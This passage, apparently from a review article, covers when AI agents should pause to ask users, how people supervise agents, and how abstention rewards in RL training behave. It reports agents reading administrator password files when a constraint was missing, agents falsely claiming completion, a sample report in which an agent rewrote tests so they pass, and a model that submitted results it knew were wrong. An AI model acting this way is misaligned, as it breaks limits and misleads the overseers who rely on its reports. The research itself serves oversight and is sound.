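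TheAgentCompany provides little evidence about timing, because the models solved at most 29% of its tasks even with the complete request. Delay still led to extra work. Among the steps agents took before receiving the answer, the share that didn't occur in runs with the complete request rose from 0% for the earliest answers to 21.7% for the latest. Some of those steps may have been useful exploration, so this share is an upper limit on the waste.

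The researchers argue that the best time to ask depends mainly on the task, because different models succeeded on much the same combinations of task and timing. But the models would also show this pattern if they found the same tasks hard regardless of when they got the answer.

### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash decide whether and when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt for all three models included a warning that critical information might be missing.

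Models that asked more often didn't succeed more often. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, though the models differ in many other ways.

The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time for any kind of detail. Yet the 43% and 50% marks both fall within the period they propose for asking about missing inputs. The models do seem to ask about goals too late, but this conclusion relies on scores pooled from all three benchmarks, and the steep early decline in those scores comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, answers about the goal had no clear effect at any time.

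The asking rates also vary between studies. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on the same benchmark, with the same instruction to ask, and found rates of 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The studies used different selections of tasks, and the software around the models may also have differed.

That software can greatly affect how often an agent asks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions with an ambiguous or missing detail, for 20,160 runs in all. On the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the harness NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%).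 One model may therefore ask more often than another in one harness and less often in a different one.

Instructions to ask for help have equally uneven effects. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) added strong instructions of this kind and a tool for asking. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% with GPT-5.5 in Codex, but from 3% to only 15% at best with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The harness also affected when models asked. In a harness shared by all models, GPT models asked early, while Claude models explored the project first. In Codex, GPT-5.5 explored more before it asked.

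Newer models do better than older ones on tasks that require asking a question, at least when the prompt tells them that a knowledgeable person is available. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77, GPT-6 Astra 65 and Gemini 4 Argon 62 in early December 2026, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores don't measure how far into the run the models asked, or whether they would have asked without being told that a person was available.

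### Gaps that agents don't notice

Agents notice some kinds of gaps in a request much more often than others. The table gives results from Huang and colleagues, who count missing inputs as missing context. When the request was complete, agents finished 77.0% of tasks, and 76.5% without breaking a rule.

| What is unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Tasks finished | Tasks finished within the rules |
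|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. But even when the goal was missing altogether, agents asked in less than a third of runs.

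Missing constraints are the most worrying case. Agents finished as many tasks as they did with the complete request, but broke the missing constraint every time. In one task, they read a file of administrator passwords that they had left alone when the request included the constraint, and a user who checked only the result would not have noticed.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers might have helped by replacing the score of each run in which the agent asked with the average score for the complete request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, because agents rarely asked in those runs. The estimate assumes that an answer helps as much as having the detail from the start, which may be too optimistic when the agent asks late.

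An agent can get stuck without a goal, but it can keep working when a rule is missing. Because it doesn't notice the gap, it neither asks the user about the rule nor states an assumption.

Agents may also find vague wording harder to notice than a missing detail. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents asked less than half as often about an ambiguous goal as about a missing one. When Pu and colleagues deleted a detail from tasks in TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of them, but it solved only 19.2% when they replaced the detail with a phrase like "the file". They suggest that such phrases make a confident wrong guess more likely.

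Agents that do ask may stop asking too early. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents turned users' questions into database queries and often submitted a query while some ambiguities remained. Requiring them to ask a set number of questions before submitting recovered much of the lost performance, but some of the questions were about details that didn't matter or that the user couldn't supply.

### Does stating an assumption help?

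Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search for sources and write long reports. They removed the scope, technical terms, user's preferences or all three from research questions, then scored each report against the original question.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. When the researchers removed every detail they could from the questions in one benchmark, GPT-5.4 asked the user in 18.1% of cases, stated an assumption in 7.6% and did neither in 74.3%. Its average score fell from 0.610 to 0.215. Its scores also fell on the other two benchmarks, where the researchers checked citations too, but its sources supported its claims about as well as before. Checking the citations therefore wouldn't have revealed that a report answered a different question.

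In three of the four kinds of altered question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing wrong. The stated assumption may not have caused the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which would hurt the report anyway. The study also scored only the first report, before a user could read the assumption and correct the agent. Still, the result suggests that an agent that notices a serious gap shouldn't count on a stated guess to produce a usable first report.

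### Harmless gaps and gaps that a search can fill

Defenders of persistence can reply that these experiments exaggerate the problem, because researchers choose to leave out details that matter. Real requests are full of gaps that a competent agent fills easily. The benign tasks of Pu and colleagues had such gaps, and asking about them brought no measurable benefit.

Wen and colleagues also found that some omissions were harmless. When they removed the severity from a question about a drug for moderate to severe eczema, the agent still covered the right cases and kept its perfect score. But when they removed "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about treating bleeding with another drug, the report focused on bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Both omissions were short descriptions of the patients, so you can't tell much from an omission's length about how much harm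 it will do.

An agent can also search before it asks, as Wang and colleagues recommend when the search is likely to succeed. In Gulati and colleagues' example of an unnamed customer table, agents eventually found the right table by listing the database's tables and examining their columns. Agents' ability to find inputs themselves may explain why, on MCP-Atlas, early answers about inputs helped less than early answers about goals.

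Searching worked less well in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Agents with unclear context used about 67,000 more tokens per run (over 60% more) than agents with the complete request, and still succeeded much less often. The researchers had deliberately included misleading sources and limited each run to five minutes. Real projects also contain outdated and conflicting files, but agents usually have more time to sort through them.

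The reply holds for many inputs and minor details, but it is weaker for goals, which often exist only in the user's head, and for rules that the agent has no reason to look for.

### What would settle how often to ask

The main unknown is how often ordinary requests contain a gap that would spoil the result. Suppose an agent asks one question before every job, which takes the user three minutes to answer. If a harmful gap wastes an hour of the user's time and the question prevents this half the time, asking saves an average of 30 minutes for each request with such a gap. Asking is then worthwhile if more than one request in ten has a harmful gap. None of these studies measured that share, because the researchers created the gaps themselves.

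A decisive experiment would randomly assign real, unedited requests to an agent that never asks, one that asks only before it starts, or one that asks whenever it sees fit. Researchers would then compare the total time users spent answering, waiting, checking and correcting, and the amount of harm that users couldn't undo. If the agents that never asked took up the least time and did no more of this harm than the others, stating assumptions instead of asking would be good enough for that kind of work.

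The researchers would need to repeat the comparison for work that is easy to redo and work that isn't, and for users who are present and users who are away. They should also include a group in which the harness always asks at the start whether anything is off limits. Agents so rarely ask about missing rules on their own that the other groups would provide little evidence of how useful the question is.

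## How people supervise a running agent and take the work back

However an agent decides to stop, a person then has to take over. This works only if the person is available, understands the state of the work and can judge it. Designers disagree about how to ensure this. One approach, the default in Claude Code, is to have the user approve each action while the agent works. Anthropic argues against rules that would make this compulsory. It thinks they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether a person can step in. Others worry that people who can step in won't notice when they need to.

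### How people supervise Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

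Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A beginner who checks every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The accounts in the automatic-approval comparison were at most five months old, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily probably give it different work, and Anthropic notes that harder tasks would lead to more interruptions by themselves.

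The interruptions show that experienced users are watching at least some of the time, but not how many mistakes they miss in the turns they don't interrupt.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Besides offering choices and asking for missing details, it stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of stops) and to get approval before acting (11%). Users sometimes interrupted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program (7% of interruptions), or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). This suggests that the model has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

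Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones. Both figures may be too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so people who review work afterwards can still undo most mistakes. In a sample of that size, however, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, though some of these may have been tests.

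Claude did all the sorting in this study, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. The figures on approval and interruption also come from one product that people use mostly for programming, where they can test the result and compare versions. Supervision may look different in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### Do people give agents too little freedom?

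Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026 instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Jumps would be likely if turn length depended only on the models' abilities, so users seem to have gradually trusted the agent with work it could have done earlier. However, the number of users was also growing fast, the product kept changing, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

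Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that staff had been intervening too much in August.

Anthropic also mentions a test by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes by the measure Anthropic used for this comparison. METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran, so the difference between them doesn't show that users give the model less freedom than it could use. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, a 42-minute turn is long enough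 for the whole task. METR's tests also involve no user who might interrupt and no real consequences, and few people would leave an agent alone with an important job that it fails half the time.

Users may have good reasons to limit an agent's autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked what would make them grant more autonomy. The developers wanted agents to be reliable, but more than half of the answers also called for limits on what the agent can do, a better view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. A more capable model alone wouldn't meet those last three requests.

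How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the person than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they reported giving agents, while differences between activities, such as planning and testing, explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation had other causes, which could include differences between individual jobs.

### More agents and larger jobs

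In newer data, people delegate more at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at OpenAI, analysed the use of Codex inside and outside the company in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They used a model to estimate from users' requests how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request in the month estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, so users often have the most to check the first time an agent hands back control.

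Most users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in organisations never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's staff, the figure was 10.7%, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point in the week. OpenAI's staff are far from typical users, because they know the models well and the company doesn't limit their usage.

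On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% of users reached about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of about three agents running around the clock. If checking an hour of an agent's work takes six minutes, the median employee would need 15 minutes a day, but the heaviest users would need more than seven hours. Wang and colleagues' model of several agents sharing one person counts the time spent answering questions but not reviewing finished work, which may well be the larger burden. Johnston and colleagues measured how long agents ran, so their data don't show how much of the output anybody read.

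Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so supervising an agent takes up a large part of their working week.

### What each way of working asks of the person

Developers have several ways to divide the work of supervision.

| Way of working | What the person has to judge | When they have to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Each action, often out of context | Throughout |
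| Agreeing on a plan first | Whether the plan would achieve the aim | At the start |
| Planning and working together | The plan and each step they share | For much of the run |
| Questions that leave the agent working | One decision at a time | Before the agent runs out of other work |
| Progress messages | Whether the agent is still on course | Whenever they choose to look |
| Review at the end | The whole result | After the run |

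A plan gives the agent a clear reason to stop when it discovers something the plan doesn't cover, though, like questions asked at the start, it can't address those discoveries in advance. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than requested wanted agents to check in when they departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

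*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that keep the person more closely involved. In Cocoa, a researcher and an agent write a plan together and then take turns carrying it out. Magentic-UI does something similar for agents that use the web, and also has guards on certain actions and a way to verify the agent's answers. Both suit work that needs the person's knowledge at many points, but they are of little use overnight because they assume that the person stays.

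Other tools let the agent contact the user without stopping. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 can use a tool for asynchronous questions to ask for clarification while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Anthropic suggests a tool that shows the user a message exactly as the model wrote it, such as a partial result or an answer to a question the user asked mid-task. Claude Fable 5 rarely calls this tool unless the system prompt specifies when. Neither company reports how users fared with these tools.

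Progress messages demand the least of the user, provided that they arrive. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer of them in long turns than Fable 5 did, so users may see nothing for minutes at a time. Messages can also be missing because the software around the model doesn't receive their text by default, or because an old instruction tells the model to save all findings for the end. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds that the newer Fable 5.2 may make its first tool call without announcing what it is about to do. Developers can ask for an announcement, which is probably worth having. In the survey, the most common reason for intervening, which 65% of developers chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A user who reads "I'll start by moving all accounts to new numbers" can correct a misunderstanding before the agent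 moves anything.

### Approval without reading

Approving every action gives the user the most control in theory, but it quickly uses up their attention. If a job takes 200 actions and the user needs 30 seconds to understand each request, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes, possibly longer than doing the job by hand. If the harness requests approval only for the five actions that would be hard to undo, reviewing them at the same pace takes two and a half minutes.

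Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without looking closely, and 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was highest for access to the internet and connected services (36%) and lowest for passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Some of this is harmless, since looking up a public web page rarely needs much thought, but it is harder to excuse approving access to sensitive files this way.

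Developers who review an agent's code closely may be no more careful than others when they approve its requests to act. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. An action such as deleting a file or reading a password may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code carefully can't make up for approving the action carelessly. Only 20% of developers said they kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

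Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of the prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, so review is likely to be least careful where people delegate most.

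Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including commands that could delete things. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check. If they are right, a request that shows which 40 files a command will delete should get more attention than one that shows only the command. But careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect code changes and to scrutinize an agent's actions.

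These answers come from volunteers who described their own behaviour. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey implausibly fast. The figures are better evidence that inattention is common than of its exact rate.

### Judging work that someone else did

Even an attentive person may struggle to judge the result. In the survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The hardest parts were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). About 69% agreed that reading line by line could no longer keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

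The developers also reported false success, with 41% saying they frequently saw an agent claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. This figure reflects only the cases they noticed.

Longer runs are harder to understand afterwards. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for periods ranging from less than half an hour to more than 19 hours. They spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of a run, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why.

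The researchers illustrate this with an agent that investigates overnight why a certain way of prompting helps on some tests and not on others. By morning, it has gone through more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also cut the number of model families from six to two and chosen a scoring rule that counts partly correct answers as wrong. Either choice could change the conclusion. The user could ask the agent about these choices, but would first have to suspect that it had made them.

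Atlas, a system by Suh and colleagues, shows an agent's run as a tree. Each branch is a direction that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, shown with the agent's reasons and the resulting files. The user can view the same files as a table, a timeline or a graph, and trace any file back to the decision behind it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary workspace that showed the conversation and the files. They reported that with Atlas they understood the agent's decisions and outputs better, connected them more easily to the research goal, and had a considerably lighter workload. Both workspaces contained the full record, so the improvement came from how Atlas presented it. However, these are the participants' impressions, and people can feel that they understand a run while missing its errors.

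### The check-ins that people write

People who expect to be away can say in advance when the agent should come back to them. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, studied how they do this. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all experienced users of agents, to choose a project that would take months and describe it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI. Participants had 20 minutes for each version.

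The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Participants mostly explained the aim to a colleague and let them decide how to reach it, but they gave the AI steps, sources and the exact form of the results because they expected it to follow instructions literally and to keep going when it should have paused.

The check-ins differed in the same way. One participant told the human colleague that they would talk at their next meeting in two weeks. The conditions for the AI were much stricter:

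- A designer wanted a report at least once a day on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. If it was ever uncertain, it should contact him at once.
- A researcher who was planning a literature review told the AI to show her its scheme for classifying papers and to wait for her approval of the search criteria before it began searching.
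- An engineer wanted a document that the AI would update every 24 hours with findings, prototypes and screen recordings.

An agent doesn't need any insight into its own work to follow the daily schedule or stop before a search. But to contact the user when it is uncertain, it must first notice the uncertainty, and in the experiments with incomplete requests it often didn't. A user who wants to be sure of being asked should therefore tie at least some check-ins to a time or a stage of the work. With a check-in at a stage, the agent may sit idle until the user replies, whereas it can post a daily report and keep working.

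Four participants also hoped check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up. In calculations of whether to interrupt the user, delay counts only as a loss, but it can be useful to someone who has to take responsibility for the result.

No agent carried out these projects, so the study shows what participants thought was necessary, not what worked. They also had in mind models from 2025, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Anthropic now tells developers that Claude Fable 5 needs only a short instruction on when to pause, not a list of every case in which it should stop. The company warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models can make the results worse.

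Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI begin a long project with a rough draft of the result and a quick trial run of the whole process. Many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe in advance what they want, and the trial run may reveal a missing permission while the user is still at the desk.

### What the final report should contain

A user who has been away first sees the work through the agent's final message. Anthropic tells Fable 5 to write this message for a reader who saw none of the earlier work. It should open with the outcome in one sentence, then name the one or two things the agent needs from the user, explaining each as if it were new. The agent should omit any shorthand and labels it invented while working. If the interface hides command output, the agent also has to repeat any output the user needs to see.

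The companies' other instructions ask the agent to disclose anything it left out and why, its assumptions, and any decisions it made on the user's behalf. These disclosures also belong in the report. OpenAI's sample prompt for a customer service agent on GPT-5.5 includes the report in its definition of success, with separate entries for the actions completed, the message to the customer, and anything that blocked the work.

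Suppose that an agent has spent the night moving a shop's customer accounts to a new database. A poor report might read:

> The migration is finished, except for the LG rows, which I skipped for now. I remapped the IDs to v2, the backfill succeeded, and all tests pass.

Every statement in it could be true. But the user can't tell what the "LG rows" are or how many there are, and has no reason to suspect that the tests pass only because the agent changed them. A better report would be:

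> I moved 8,188 of the 8,400 customer accounts to the new database. The shop is still using the old one. I left out 212 accounts because they have no email address, which the new database requires. I assumed customers could get new account numbers, so the numbers on old invoices no longer match. All 64 tests pass, but I rewrote nine of them to expect the new numbers, so those nine can't show whether changing the numbers was right. Before you switch the shop over, you'll need to decide whether to keep the new numbers and what to do with the 212 accounts. Until then, you can discard my work without affecting the shop.

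The report takes less than a minute to read. The user learns which decision matters most, why the tests don't settle it, and how long they have to change it. The deadline is easy to forget, but it determines whether the user has to deal with the report before breakfast or can leave it until the afternoon.

When the agent lists its assumptions, it should start with those that would be hardest to reverse. It can leave out any that don't affect what the user does next.

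A report depends on what the agent has noticed, so even a clear, well-organised one can leave out an assumption the agent missed. For important work, the user also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account, such as a list of changed files or the result of a check the agent couldn't edit.

### Do people catch errors when they take work back?

Usage records can't show how carefully users check an agent's work, because a user who accepts a result without comment may have checked it thoroughly or not at all. Surveys can't show it either, because people are poor judges of how much these tools help them. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster, and another in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure.

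A direct test would use finished jobs in which the researchers know every error. Some jobs would be sound, and others would contain a missing part, a wrong assumption, an unrequested change or a false statement in the report. People who know the field would take over each job with one of several aids, such as the agent's report alone, the report with a list of changes, or a view of the whole run like the one in Atlas. The researchers would measure how many errors people found, how often they rejected sound work, and how long they took. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, they would need roughly 90 errors reviewed with each aid, far more than 14 participants could cover with one run each.

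Errors in the study should be as rare as they are in real work, because participants who found one in every second job would soon check more carefully than they normally do. Harmful commands should also be rare, so the researchers could hide one among a few hundred harmless approval requests and record who approves it. Some participants should give the agent the job themselves and return to it the next morning, because someone who knows what they wanted may spot a wrong assumption that a stranger would accept.

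If people catch most errors in finished work but few in approval requests, developers should request approval only for actions that can't be undone, and otherwise have users focus on reviewing the finished work. If people catch few errors either way, handing the work back to them would offer little protection, and developers would have to rely more on separate checks and on limiting what an agent can touch.

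## Can agents be trained to stop and ask well?

Developers give agents completion checks, step limits and long instructions about when to ask. Many of these measures may be temporary if training can teach a model to judge for itself when to stop and when to ask, but otherwise developers will have to keep them, however capable models become.

Most of the relevant training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts the same task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about ending a run therefore depends on how the program scores each kind of ending.

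### What the reward pays for

The simplest reward scheme gives 1 for a correctly finished task and 0 for everything else. If an agent has done what it can and has a 0.3 chance of being right, it can expect 0.3 for claiming completion and 0 for handing the work back with an admission that it may be wrong. Claiming completion has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so this scheme encourages false claims of success. It also discourages questions if the training includes no user to answer them, because an agent that stops to ask then gets 0.

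Suppose instead that a false claim subtracts c, while handing back still scores 0. If p is the chance that the work is right, a claim is worth

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.75 for c = 3. At p = 0.3 and c = 1, a claim is worth −0.4, so the agent should hand the work back. A developer can take c from the user's situation. If a finished job saves an hour and a false claim wastes three, c is 3.

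The same scheme can include a penalty k for each question. The value of a claim can also be written as p(1 + c) − c, so any increase in p raises that value by 1 + c times as much. An agent that would otherwise claim completion should therefore ask when the answer would raise its chance of success by more than k/(1 + c). With k = 0.1 and c = 1, this threshold is 5 percentage points.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that with c = 1 the threshold stays at 0.5 however hard the tasks are. This isn't a problem for users, because a false claim does the same damage on a hard task as on an easy one. The paper proposes a reward for giving up that varies with difficulty: 1 on questions the model never gets right, 0 on those it gets right half the time, and −1 on those it always gets right. When the model is right half the time, an attempt is also worth 0 on average, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The new reward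 only strengthens the incentive to give up below the threshold and to attempt an answer above it.

### How a penalty can produce an agent that always gives up

The threshold describes what an agent should do once it can estimate p, which a model in training may not have learned to do yet. If half the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, half are hard, with a 0.1 chance, and c is 3, an agent that always claims completion averages −1. One that claims success only on the easy tasks averages 0.3, but it must be able to tell the two kinds apart. Handing back every task scores 0, which is much better than −1 and requires no judgement. Once the agent stops making claims, though, it no longer gets feedback on which ones would have been right.

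*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can drift towards declining almost every question when answering everything loses points on average, the model can choose to decline, and its decisions on different questions depend on a shared, limited signal of confidence. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which ought to prevent the drift. But as answers become rare, the penalty's effect weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs towards zero, which looks like progress on the developer's chart.

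In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the model stop answering questions it could still solve within the first ten training steps. One run with a larger model recovered, but only late in training.

A common training method makes the problem worse because it cancels the effect of the penalty's size when the model rarely answers. The method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts decline to answer and one gives a wrong answer with a penalty of 4.5, the wrong answer scores −2.65. It would score the same with a penalty of 1, and a right answer in its place would score +2.65. Because the two scores are equal in size, the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5, instead of the intended 0.82.

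Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline during training. The model always answers and states a confidence r, and its reward is 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when r matches the true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 0.9 gives 0.43. The developer applies a confidence threshold for declining only when people use the model. In their experiments, this method raised accuracy, the number of questions answered and the quality of the confidence estimates.

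The method also lets one model serve users with different stakes. It works for completion claims, which the harness can hold back if the stated confidence is too low, but not for irreversible actions halfway through the job, because the agent has to decide before it acts.

### Teaching a search agent to give up

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that such training easily goes wrong in an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. They gave the agent 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a small fixed reward for declining. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for declining led it to decline 99.9% of the questions. The same training without that reward produced a model that answered 49.3% correctly. Declining therefore earned much less reward than trying to answer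 could have, but it was easier to learn than a search of several steps.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch declined 52.2% of the test questions, while a model that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples declined 1.8%.

The researchers' own method first measures how often an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly. The agent gets a larger reward for declining questions that this version usually gets wrong. To keep the agent from giving up too readily, the method lowers this reward by raising the success rate to a power between 0 and 1. With a success rate of 0.3 and a power of 0.2, for example, the reward for declining is about 0.21 instead of 0.7, which is less than the average reward of 0.3 for an attempt. If the model declines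 more often than expected during training, the reward for declining drops further.

The table shows the results for every 1,000 questions, starting in each case from the model that had learned from examples.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Reward adjusted to each question | 529 | 279 | 192 |

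The adjusted reward removed 157 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. This is a net gain for any user who minds a wrong answer at least 15% as much as they value a right one. Task success fell, but by much less than with the fixed reward. The method needs training questions with known answers, and the researchers tested it mainly on one small model.

This agent declines at the end of its search, whereas *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model give up at any point in its reasoning, with a fixed reward that controls how often it does so. This could save computation on hopeless attempts.

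### HiL-Bench

A good question may let an agent finish a task that it would otherwise give up on. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale Labs built HiL-Bench in April 2026 to measure whether agents ask such questions. It has 300 tasks, half of them software problems and half requests that the agent must turn into database queries. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one request is for "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick".

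Agents can't guess the missing details or find them in the project, and they usually discover what's missing only by working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing details in database requests when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it could only read the requests. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

The agent puts its questions to a tool. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the reply is "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

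Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one question and finds one of the gaps scores 33%, with 100% precision and 20% recall.

The table gives the original results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
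|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
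| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. If it has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four only about 13% of the time.

Noticing a problem and acting on it also turned out to be different skills. The researchers examined 20 of the database tasks that Opus 4.6 failed by pursuing the wrong goal or inventing something, even though it could ask questions. In eight of them, it had explicit evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. Training an agent only to recognize when it might be wrong wouldn't correct this.

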